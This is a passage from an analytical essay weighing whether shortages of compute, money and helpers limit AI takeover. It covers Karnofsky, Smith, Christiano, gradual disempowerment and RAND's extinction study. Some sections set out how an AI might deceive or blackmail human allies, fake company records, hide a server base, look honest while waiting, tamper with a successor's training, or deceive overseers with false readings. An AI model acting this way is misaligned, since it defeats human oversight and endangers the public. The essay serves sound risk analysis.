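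A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 317 million years. The company that trained the system could use the same amount of computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve members of the American armed forces, and equal to about 6 per cent of the world's five billion people of working age.

Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with biological brains. Karnofsky chose values that suit an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training is about ten times the computing power that the report expects to be available by then. He says that the central estimates throughout would give an even larger population, but at a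 later date. The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| FLOP to train | FLOP per second to run one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | about 1 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁵ | about 300,000 |

The calculation also assumes that training is one enormous run, after which all the hardware is free for other work. It assumes that each copy needs a fixed amount of computing power, though models that reason at length before they answer use far more than models that reply at once. Karnofsky described a similar situation in the 80,000 Hours interview, but he imagined a company gaining a million researchers, not hundreds of millions, and said the number depends on how much companies spend on running each AI.

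The 2022 conclusion is that people have a "civilization-level problem" if the AI population is in the same ballpark as the human one. A million skilled workers who never sleep would be formidable, but they would be only about 0.03 per cent of the world's workforce, so the argument would rely much more on the population growing after the first year.

### From copies to money

In the Cold Takes post, copies of an AI earn money using the skills of highly paid people, including software engineers, scientists and quantitative traders, who use mathematical models to buy and sell in financial markets. The copies, or whoever runs them, spend the earnings on hardware to run more copies. An AI could also rent server time through a human ally or by impersonating a human, since customers don't need to show up in person. Some copies would look for ways to run more AIs on the same chips. Karnofsky thinks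 the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

But somebody has to buy what the copies produce. Traders profit from other people's mistakes, which get scarcer as more traders look for them, so a million brilliant traders would not each earn as much as one would alone. Software sells quickly, but most other products need prototypes, parts, safety trials and often a regulator's approval before they earn anything. A company with valuable designs could borrow against them in the meantime. A firm that suddenly gained a million employees would also struggle to find useful work for them all. AI managers might help, especially in research that divides easily into separate projects.

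More copies are also of limited use when the missing input is physical. In the two-input formula, copies increase I but not R, so when σ is below one they face the same ceiling as a single better mind would. Even Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay that takes explosive growth in physical production seriously, says that some kinds of technical progress might not speed up until that growth has begun, because they need physical infrastructure for experiments.

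Karnofsky would answer that the copies use their money to buy physical inputs. This is reasonable for anything on sale, although a factory takes time to build however rich the buyer is. The loop is most plausible for AI research, which needs chips but no chemicals or test animals.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky imagines an AI company that suddenly gains a million copies of its best few dozen researchers, but no more chips. He argues that extra talent must be worth something even when chips are scarce, because companies already pay enormous sums for a single top researcher. The company would also shift its efforts towards work that takes a lot of thought and little computing. Some people expect little to change, since the company would still have to run its experiments on the same machines. Karnofsky puts the chance of an explosion, with several years of progress within six to twelve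 months, at 50/50.

### A place nobody can switch off

People can switch off the servers the AIs run on, however many copies there are. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs. They would therefore want what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property they controlled where they could run servers, do research and build equipment.

The Cold Takes post suggests several ways AIs could get servers or territory under their own control. They might recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or honest promises of better treatment later. The allies could follow the AIs' instructions for making money, then rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only human property. Or the AIs might find security holes in their own company's systems and fake the records to hide that they were using the servers for themselves instead of doing their jobs.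 If AIs already operated large numbers of military drones, they might defend a piece of territory or strike a deal with a government.

Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger. If the world had plenty of computing power but few AIs, a single escaped system could make a few copies of itself, find some allies and rent more servers, with little competition. To outsiders, the operation might look like a group of people running a trading business.

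Karnofsky's claim that a relatively modest property could house a huge AI population is doubtful because of the electricity required. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, so it could run about ten copies on his assumptions. At that efficiency, 300 million copies would need 30 million chips and more than 20 gigawatts before any cooling, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Chips are improving, but even a tenfold gain would leave the demand at about 2 gigawatts, as much as a power station produces and hard to conceal. After the same gain, a million copies would need only 7 megawatts, which a trading firm might plausibly use. A hidden headquarters could therefore exist, but it would hold a small fraction of the 300 million copies that make the argument frightening. Splitting the copies among many sites,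 which Karnofsky also suggests, would make each site less conspicuous but require more allies, any of whom might talk.

Another difficulty is the cost of the original computer. At about a dollar for 10¹⁷ FLOP, a rough price for 2021, the training run would have cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. If prices halve every two and a half to four years, it would still cost about $160 billion to $740 billion in 2036. A government would probably pay for a project of that size, or at least watch it closely, and would have its own plans for the machines. Rival states might put their first human-level AIs to work on weapons, mines and surveillance rather than leave them free to make money.

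That would put the copies under tighter control, but it could also help them. A state that feared spies and missile strikes might build its AI centre as a fortress with its own power supply and an isolated, loyal staff. If the AIs there turned against people, they would already have a defended base. Competition would also push whoever was behind to skip safety work.

Finally, chips fail and must be replaced, and power stations need fuel and crews. An AI that killed the people who do this work would not last long unless machines could replace them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee, the journalist who stressed relationships in 2014, thinks it may never happen. Until it does, a far-sighted AI has a strong reason to keep people alive and working. This dependence does not protect against an AI that plans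 badly, or against a person who uses AI to do harm and doesn't care what happens to the chips.

### The chance of getting caught

Karnofsky expects a conspiracy of this size to produce some warning signs, but doubts that they would be enough. In the Cold Takes post, he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people avoid isolated, hopeless attacks until they see a chance to win together, and then quickly start fighting. Before that moment, bugs, errors or other unusual conditions might lead to scattered incidents in which people catch an AI stealing or lying, but in his scenario the world keeps using AI despite them.

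Large numbers of copies make secrecy harder. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away in a year, there would be 300 leaks a year on average. Even at one in a billion, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 26 per cent. These figures assume that the copies are independent, but copies of a single model are not. They might all stay silent for the same reason, or all make the same mistake when somebody asks the right question. The second possibility gives investigators an advantage they don't have with human conspirators, since they can put the same question to a copy thousands of times.

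The records may be missing, though. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky points out that many business customers use AI under agreements that require every exchange to be deleted. If an AI did serious damage while working for such a customer, investigators might blame the customer or never find out what had happened.

He also assumes that AIs from different companies would cooperate. If they didn't, one company's systems could help expose another's. In 2022 he argued that a balance of power would not help people if the AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate. By 2025 he saw coordination between AIs at different companies as probably one of their main obstacles. AIs with different goals may not trust each other, like bank robbers who want the same money. He still thought people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over.

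### Karnofsky's later views

In the later 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said that when two sides fight, it matters who starts with more and who is defending their own ground. People would have both advantages over AIs. Better technology can overcome both, so he regards research and development as the AI ability to worry about. As long as AIs can't match a good human research team, even when given plenty of resources and help, he finds it very hard to imagine them taking over the world. The two cases in which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to satisfy the original researchers suggest that AI was still below that level in 2026, at least for open-ended questions.

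This brings Karnofsky closer to the sceptics than the 2022 post might suggest. If AIs overcome their lack of resources through new technology, then titotal's and Constantin's arguments apply directly, because developing new weapons and robots requires experiments. The AIs would have to acquire laboratories before they had the technology that was supposed to make acquiring resources easy. Karnofsky still differs from them in expecting a huge increase in the number of researchers to make a large difference, even though discoveries tend to get harder as a field matures.

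Karnofsky is less worried than many people about AI persuading strangers. He argues that a million more scientists would speed up a science, but a million more persuasion experts would achieve little, since political campaigns spend heavily and barely change how people vote. This weakens the idea that AIs could win over whole populations. It matters less for the headquarters, which might need only a few dozen allies out of billions of people, because average effects are weak evidence about the people who are easiest to persuade. Karnofsky does worry about AI companions, whose users might become totally loyal to them.

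The 2022 story included infiltrating the world's computers, but in 2025 he called cyberattacks an overrated risk. He said that attacks on infrastructure had done little damage so far and that operators usually restart the equipment by hand within hours. That record comes mainly from human attackers. The Hugging Face break-in a year later did far less damage than a blackout, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the older record.

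He also thinks that a biological weapon would be one of the worst choices for an AI that wants power, because an attack would make people furious and alert without giving the AI control of anything. He still considers biological weapons a more serious danger than cyberattacks, and his reasoning about AI doesn't apply to a human terrorist who wants only to kill.

A large population of AIs could also help people. If human-level AIs could not yet take over, people could set them to work on safety. Karnofsky thinks a few months of this could produce thousands or even millions of years' worth of research. He has also warned that a small group of people could use the same workforce to seize power. The group would not need to hide a headquarters or recruit allies for the AIs, since it would already own the computers.

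In his view, an early AI that wanted power would often do best to wait, staying helpful and honest so that nobody had a reason to suspect it. Its main problem would be that the company might replace it with a newer model that didn't share its goals, which could tempt it to tamper with the newer model's training. If it could safely wait, it would have no need to steal money or set up a secret base, because people would put it in charge of more and more.

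## The case that people will hand over the missing resources

On this third view, shortages of money, machines and helpers limit AI today, but companies, armies and laboratories are removing those limits because they benefit from doing so. An AI that stays useful while people give it more authority each year does not need to steal money or build a secret base, and it may not even need to want power.

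On this argument, R in the two-input formula grows because the owners of machines connect them to AI, even if the AI is bad at theft or persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people and institutions control the resources and can refuse to hand them over, and the disagreement is about whether they will refuse.

### A system that can only talk

The economics blogger Noah Smith has argued both sides of this question. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), written a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he listed six ways humanity could die out fairly quickly: nuclear war, biological weapons, other catastrophic weapons, mass suicide, extermination by robots and environmental disaster. He then asked how a large language model (LLM), which only produced text and only when asked, could cause any of them.

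He found no plausible way. He argued that an officer with launch codes could ask a chatbot whether to fire, but anyone foolish enough to do that would be dangerous anyway. Robots did not take orders in ordinary language. A model could teach terrorists to make a weapon, but only from published material that a determined search would also find. It might talk people into destroying themselves, as cults and despots already do, but if people can be persuaded to use a weapon that way, it will be misused sooner or later anyway. A rogue model would probably also talk people into smaller foolish acts first, which would put everyone else on guard.

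Readers complained that hardly anyone in AI safety feared the chatbots of 2023 themselves. Smith's argument describes those chatbots fairly well, because they could act on the world only through a person who read their output. Its weakness is an exception that Smith mentioned in passing. He wrote that AI systems could not use a bank's computers "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do", and companies have since built systems that operate other software.

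### What Smith missed about code

In *My thoughts on AI safety* (December 2025), Smith was still "not very afraid" that a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. About two months later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he attributed some of his gloomier tone to his pet rabbit being sick, but said that his fear of a catastrophe had also grown.

He now thinks his mistake was to treat LLMs and chatbots as the same thing. A chatbot is one way of using an LLM. The same model can also write computer code, because code is a language too. Code is easier to learn than human languages because a computer can check whether a program works. LLMs can now write code from start to finish with little human involvement. Any equipment that runs on software is therefore a possible actuator for a system that can reach it.

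This has not made Smith much more afraid of robot armies. To do without people, an AI would have to control mining and refining, chip manufacturing, data centre construction and robot production. He thinks robotics is still rudimentary, that AI will need humans to act for it in the physical world for years, and that it also lacks the long memory it would need to survive alone. He expects an AI advanced enough to run that whole chain to prefer peaceful coexistence anyway, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. This last argument is weak. Rich societies are peaceful partly because they gain from trading with each other, and Amodei points out that if AIs become thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trade with humans not worth the trouble.

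Smith is more worried about farming. He says that more or less every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in the developed world runs on software, and that AI will soon write all of it. An AI system could then stop the machines with a malicious update, and he thinks people would begin to starve within weeks. That seems too fast, because farmers harvest grain once or twice a year and store it. A stoppage would do the most damage at planting or harvest.

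Smith also worries that nobody would be able to repair the software. He cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about what they had just done than those who coded by hand. This is evidence that people learn less when AI does the work, but it doesn't show that experienced engineers lose their skills, or that a country would run out of such engineers within the ten years he has in mind.

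His greatest fear is a human terrorist who uses AI to design viruses and to take over automated virology laboratories that make them. The laboratories would have made the takeover possible by removing their own staff from the process to work faster.

Smith expects economic pressure to remove people from work where data is plentiful, results are easy to verify and nothing physical slows things down. Programming fits all three conditions well, but virology fits them badly because someone has to grow a new virus to find out whether it works. Farming is also a poor fit because its machines depend on weather and spare parts. So he would expect people to stop checking software long before they leave the laboratory. But if that software runs the laboratory or the harvester, the loss of those checks already matters there.

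### Why owners would stop checking

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general version of the argument. It argues that people could lose control of their future without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI plotting to take power. A firm that insists on strict human oversight would lose business to one that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, because AI decides faster and is cheap to copy. Employing people also brings taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Firms that expect to automate a task stop training people to do it, which makes automation harder to avoid.

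A simple calculation shows when a firm would drop its human checks. Suppose a person can review each decision an AI makes for $5 and catches every mistake. An unnoticed mistake costs the firm $10,000 and outsiders, such as people living near its factory, $1 million.

| Chance of a mistake | Average loss to the firm per decision | Average loss to outsiders per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
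| 1 in 10,000 | $1 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.01 | $1 |

If the error rate is one in 1,000, the firm keeps the reviewer. At one in 10,000, it saves money by dismissing the reviewer, even though the outsiders would pay twenty times the cost of the review. A law that made the firm pay for all the damage would reverse that decision. At one in a million, the firm would dismiss the reviewer even under that law, because the average loss to everyone combined is only about a dollar.

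As AI becomes more reliable, expected harm falls and the reason to keep a person in charge weakens, but the worst mistake is equally bad in every row. The averages also don't show whether mistakes happen separately or together. If a million decisions a day go through the same model, a one-in-a-million error rate could mean one mistake every day, or a million mistakes on a single day about once every 2,700 years. A firm's records would reveal the first pattern, but under the second they would show no mistakes until the day they all happened. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, had this kind of danger in mind in April 2023 when he warned of "a lot of correlated failures" if companies hurried to build LLMs into the whole economy (quoted in full in Willison, 2023).

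Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy and the state treat people tolerably well partly because both depend on them. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of its income for over a century. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what gets produced. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but steadily lose influence. In the worse one, AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to meet basic needs. The harm in this account comes from people losing control of resources, without any attack. It would be hard to test for in advance, because the early stages would look like ordinary economic growth.

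### Useful systems with aims of their own

Handing over resources is more dangerous if some of the systems do seek power. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, combines the two ideas. Its first half is about AI trained to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force that rewards its AI for reducing complaints may eventually find the AI suppressing them. People would notice and correct such problems for a while, until the systems became too complicated for them to follow.

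The second half concerns systems that try to increase their own influence. Christiano thinks training could produce them by accident, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Such a system would at first be useful and look harmless. It would earn money for its owners and give sensible advice, so that people consulted it more often. Testing would not easily expose it, because it would try to meet whatever standard the testers set.

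Eventually people would depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if a large number failed together. Christiano expects the failure to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems misbehave and the disruption pushes others into situations unlike their training. It could also happen quietly. A general might give an order, find that the automated forces ignore it, and then find that orders meant to fix the problem are ignored too. People might deal well with small failures and still get no medium-sized warning before the failure they cannot recover from.

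Karnofsky's AIs have to hide a headquarters, whereas the systems Christiano describes work openly on their owners' property. His scenario requires less of the AI, but people must keep giving it more authority for years. Christiano does not estimate how often training would produce such systems, and he says any precise picture of the catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay that answers Smith and other sceptics, describes a hostile system that deliberately uses this dependence. It advises an AI company, which keeps it secret because its advice is better than the competition's. The system copies itself into rival companies and persuades one of them to sell robots and drones, which people buy because they are profitable. Countries then automate their industries and armies to keep up with one another. The title refers to Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged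 Iranian nuclear equipment while showing technicians false readings. In the essay, people likewise keep trusting their screens after they have lost control.

According to the essay, automating the economy is the hard part, and killing people afterwards is comparatively easy. This agrees with Smith about robots, and it means that the most dangerous step takes years of visible construction. But people would have ordered the factories themselves, so they would have no obvious reason to be alarmed.

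### Fewer people to refuse an order

Handing work to AI would also make it easier for rulers to misuse their power. Amodei argues that today's autocracies can only be as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that many people have limits. A ruler with AI would not need those people, because armed drones could follow citizens and software could read everyone's messages and list the disloyal. Such rulers already have money and authority, and AI would replace their scarcest resource, willing helpers.

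Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 cooperate is about 1 in 23,000. If automation reduces the number of people needed to ten, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real plots can survive some refusals, and soldiers tend to refuse together or not at all, so these figures exaggerate how much protection comes from needing many people. Sometimes that protection fails completely. Kulveit and colleagues note that ideologies have driven people to genocide.

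A government that replaced its soldiers with drones would still depend on human workers to build, fuel and repair them until machines did those jobs too. These workers would have much less chance to object than a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd, because a mechanic repairing a drone doesn't know where it will fly months later.

Amodei worries about democracies as well, because laws that stop an army from turning on its own citizens work partly because many people would have to break them. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people, perhaps only one, would control them. He includes AI companies, one of which he runs, among the possible culprits, but says they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

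Citizens can also put pressure on a government by withholding their work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, and Amodei thinks democracy ultimately relies on the economy needing the population. Neither shows how much of a government's restraint comes from this need and how much from law, habit or belief. Studying states that live on oil revenue could help answer this, since they already depend less on taxing their citizens' work.

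### How much people have handed over so far

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on slow adoption date from 2025 or earlier. Amodei, whose company sells AI to businesses, says businesses are adopting it much faster than any previous technology, although he knows of places where adoption will take years. He gives no figure for the speed.

He describes strong engineers in his own industry who hand over almost all of their coding to AI, and he says AI now writes much of the code at Anthropic. This fits Smith's rule, since programming is the work where a computer can most easily check the result.

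Using AI is different from giving it authority. A firm may let an AI draft letters to customers but require an employee to approve every refund. An agent that issues refunds by itself has some authority, and one that can open a valve in a chemical plant has far more. A survey of how many firms use AI would count all these firms alike, so we couldn't learn from it how many AI systems can spend money or control machinery without a person's approval. The share of firms using AI is an upper limit on the share that have given it authority, which is probably much lower.

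Authority matters most in the armed forces. In 2026 Amodei wrote that most of the weapons in use in Ukraine and Taiwan were not fully autonomous, and that such weapons were "coming, but not here today". Drone warfare was already common, but a person still usually controlled the drone, so the handover of military authority was still mostly a prediction.

Farms, power grids and other infrastructure have long relied on ordinary software, but that is different from giving AI control of them. Smith expects AI to write the software for farm machines, but he does not claim that it already writes most of it. An AI that writes a tractor's code has less power than one that can update every tractor overnight, because the manufacturer can test the code before releasing it. The argument that owners will give AI control of infrastructure therefore depends mainly on what they stand to gain, and there is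 little direct evidence for it so far.

### Will people keep handing over control?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Amodei replies that slow adoption only delays the danger, and that new firms will displace old ones that hesitate. His reply is more convincing for a software company or an insurer than for a power station, because a start-up can take customers from a slow insurer within a few years but can't run a reactor without a licence. Regulators can also refuse to let the owners of dangerous equipment remove human checks, as long as they resist pressure from the industry. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that regulators will resist, because companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on changing policy and public opinion.

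Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this kind of account every feedback loop increases the danger and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects strikes, political movements and conflict, and expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. People also act on what they believe is coming. Just as a rumour of failure can ruin a sound bank, a widespread belief that AI will take everyone's power could lead people to resist long before it did.

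According to the account of gradual disempowerment, people who object will lose to competitors. Christiano likewise expects some states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička is right that this outcome isn't automatic, because people have restrained profitable technologies before. But his historical comparisons are meant to illustrate patterns and do not measure how often resistance succeeds. He does not find resistance wholly reassuring, since he thinks the worst disruption could come from social conflict over AI that people expect but that doesn't exist yet.

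Other AIs might also protect people from a faulty one. Smith thinks a strike by farm software is unlikely to end civilisation because no company has a monopoly on AI. If the AI that maintains the harvesters turned hostile, people could ask another company's AI to do the repairs. A reader made the same point in reply to *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, and added that the AI in the story never becomes able to kill everyone if people keep control of dangerous equipment.

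Amodei gives two reasons to doubt this defence. AI companies train their systems in similar ways, sometimes perhaps from the same few base models, so the rescuing AI might have the same fault as the hostile one. And some weapons are much easier to use than to defend against, so a few hostile systems could do great damage before the friendly ones responded. Smith himself accepts that the AIs might collude, or that the hostile one might lock people out. The rescuing system would also need passwords, the original code, and machines that still accept new instructions. An owner can prepare by keeping an older working version and a manual control, but these precautions cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

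The computational biologist Claus Wilke has answered Smith's fear of AI-designed viruses, and Belshaw quotes him at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke says that viruses generally face a trade-off between how deadly they are and how easily they spread, and that an AI could not find a way around it without extensive and expensive experiments. This is a good reason to doubt that a lone terrorist with a chatbot could design the viruses in Smith's story. But the objection is weaker if automated laboratories let AI systems run experiments freely.

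Finally, people might be unable to take control back after a bad experience. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, Christiano imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, the AIs could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change, and almost everybody doing anything in the world would be an AI that opposed reversing it. With far fewer systems, the practical obstacle is having no other way to do the work. An electricity company can switch off a faulty system at once if it still employs enough people to run its grid by hand, but if it dismissed them years ago, it has to leave the system running while it trains replacements.

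## What the worst outcomes would physically require

The three positions first disagree on a factual question: how much of what the worst disasters would require does not exist yet or would be hard for an AI or a malicious person to get. If the means of killing everyone already existed and were easy to get, a shortage of resources would protect people very little. RAND, an American research organisation, examined the most extreme case in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025).

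### RAND's test

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, led the study with an engineer and a mathematician, and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone. They did not count catastrophes that left survivors. They also did not consider whether an AI would want to cause extinction.

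This is a good way to test a claim that harm has a limit, since one workable scenario would refute the hypothesis. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, because three people examined three routes, and a system cleverer than they are might find another. The hypothesis also includes the word "conclusively", so a scenario that only might work would not refute it.

### Nuclear war

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if an AI could launch them all, Vermeer's team thought some people would most likely survive. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, an effect called *nuclear winter*. But an AI that aimed at the places with the most to burn would still put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped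 out the dinosaurs. The researchers "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes their report at length.

The number of warheads limits an attack, and better planning cannot increase it on the day. Governments can build more, though, and in the mid-1980s they had about 70,000 in total.

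A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* disagrees with RAND about nuclear war. In October 2026 it listed 17 threats to human health and found that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction this century, although it considered both unlikely. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission's concern about nuclear war is famine, which would reach every region, including those far from the fighting. The commission compared the threats by the years of healthy life that would be lost, according to UA.NEWS's *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. That measure is sensible for comparing war with smoking, but it does not show whether a few thousand people would survive the famine, which could reach every region without killing everyone in any of them. RAND's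 reasoning addresses survival more directly, although climate scientists still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce.

RAND concluded that an AI could not "at present" get the weapons launched, because the command systems have strict safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). RAND also considered three ways this might change. A government might give AI a part in the decision to launch. An AI might use propaganda about an enemy or false sensor readings to deceive the people who decide, who would then be helping it without knowing. Or it might break into the control systems over a network when safeguards were weak and take control of the weapons itself.

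These safeguards last only as long as governments maintain them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but signed no treaty. The Lancet commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, so the safeguards have come under strain even without AI.

### Engineered disease

Vermeer considers disease a plausible extinction threat, although people have survived every plague in history. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a disease would have to be extraordinarily deadly to leave fewer than that:

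| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

RAND's researchers judged that a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The AI would have difficulty reaching communities that shut themselves off once they saw what was happening. By then, most of the people who run power stations and data centres would be dead, and the AI would almost certainly lose the infrastructure it depends on before it could reach them. It would also have needed human helpers, or robots capable of general work, to make and release the diseases. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

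The table may make survival look easier than it would be. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly review, says that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people live in, and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Survivors' chances depend on where they are as well as how many there are. If 8,200 survivors were spread evenly across the world's countries, there would be about 40 in each, and most would never find one another. An island of 8,200 people that closed its ports in time would have a much better chance. RAND's researchers also point out that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, and that an attacker might combine several methods.

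### Deliberate warming

Vermeer's team found that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone even if an AI sped it up, because people could move, eventually to the poles. However, industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

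The researchers called this route "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It came closest to proving them wrong, but they also said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. A government with a large chemical industry would already have much of what it needed, but it would lack a reason to do it and a way to hide the work.

Hiding the production would be hard. Making 300 million tonnes of gas in 30 years would require factories to produce 10 million tonnes a year. If only 1 per cent of that leaked from storage, the leak would be almost eight times as large as one that atmospheric scientists reported in 2018, of about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. A year later, other scientists traced much of that release to eastern China. Detection would depend on monitoring stations looking for the right gases and on people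 being able to trust the readings, which is why RAND's researchers say an AI would have to conceal the effects of its actions as well as the actions themselves.

### What an AI would need

RAND's researchers identified four things that an AI would need on any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
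- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep working without human maintainers, because it would have to finish the job after society collapsed

Vermeer says that an AI would fail without all four, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But he thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

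If an AI had a 1 in 5 chance of meeting each of the four requirements, and these chances were independent, its chance of meeting all four would be 1 in 625. They are probably not independent, since an AI that was good at deceiving people would find it easier to get control of a chemical plant. If any AI that met one requirement always met the other three, the chance would be 1 in 5. Having four requirements therefore gives less protection than the 1 in 625 figure suggests.

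A person who uses AI to try to cause one of the worst outcomes supplies the objective and perhaps some of the access, so the AI has fewer requirements to meet.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch more closely for new diseases and invest in AI safety research. Apart from the safety research, all of these take resources away from an attacker, and they work equally well against human attackers.

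### Control before extinction

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply by the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. Its main argument is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, about 0.01 per cent. The reply argues that an AI would likewise need only enough force to make resistance seem pointless, and once in control could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". It concludes that the test should be whether an AI could take control, which it considers much easier than killing everyone directly.

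RAND's requirements become much easier to meet after a takeover. An AI that ruled would have nobody to hide from. It could order people to build chemical plants and keep its computers running until machines were able to replace them. The German occupation of the Netherlands is an example of what control makes possible. With a population register and the cooperation of many Dutch officials, the Germans deported and murdered about 100,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews.

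But the Rotterdam example shows little about what taking control requires. The Dutch surrendered after five days of fighting an invader that had bombers, tanks and troops already in the country. The 1,150 deaths show how few people a conqueror may have to kill once it has an army, but not how an AI with an internet connection would get one. The Observatory suggests that an AI might steal from banks, hire people and manipulate what the public believes, but the sceptics dispute that this would work. Its reply shows that control would probably make extinction possible eventually, but not that an AI could take control.

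The occupation also ended after five years, because Germany's enemies controlled most of the world outside it. An AI that wanted unlimited time would have to leave no such enemies anywhere. In the discussion below the reply, one of the reply's defenders assumes the AI has billions of years to carry out its plans. If people had a 1 per cent chance each year of overthrowing it, its rule would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. But an AI might not need 500 years, and it might make rebellion harder as time went on.

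Vermeer's later report, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), gives some reason to worry about how people would regain control. Vermeer considered disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised AI to fight the rogue one, and found none of them reliable. However, he assumed that the rogue AI had already spread around the world, and governments would have more options earlier. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of an exercise that starts earlier, in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

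Today's AI systems can't cause people to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios writes that AI would have to get much better at planning by itself over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Only the last depends mainly on resources. A more intelligent system might acquire the others as skills, so the limits on loss of control look more temporary than the limits on extinction. The Lancet commission puts more weight on access, and considers loss of control especially dangerous if AI systems can reach financial networks, key infrastructure or physical tools.

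Loss of control could begin without an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) says it would most likely emerge gradually, as AI came to influence social and economic decisions. At the highest level of the report's severity scale, corrective measures no longer work. In *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a discussion among five RAND experts, Benjamin Boudreaux says he fears a similar "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and people's ability to act. He adds that it does not require superintelligence. Even a thorough study of deliberate attempts to kill everyone would miss this kind of harm.

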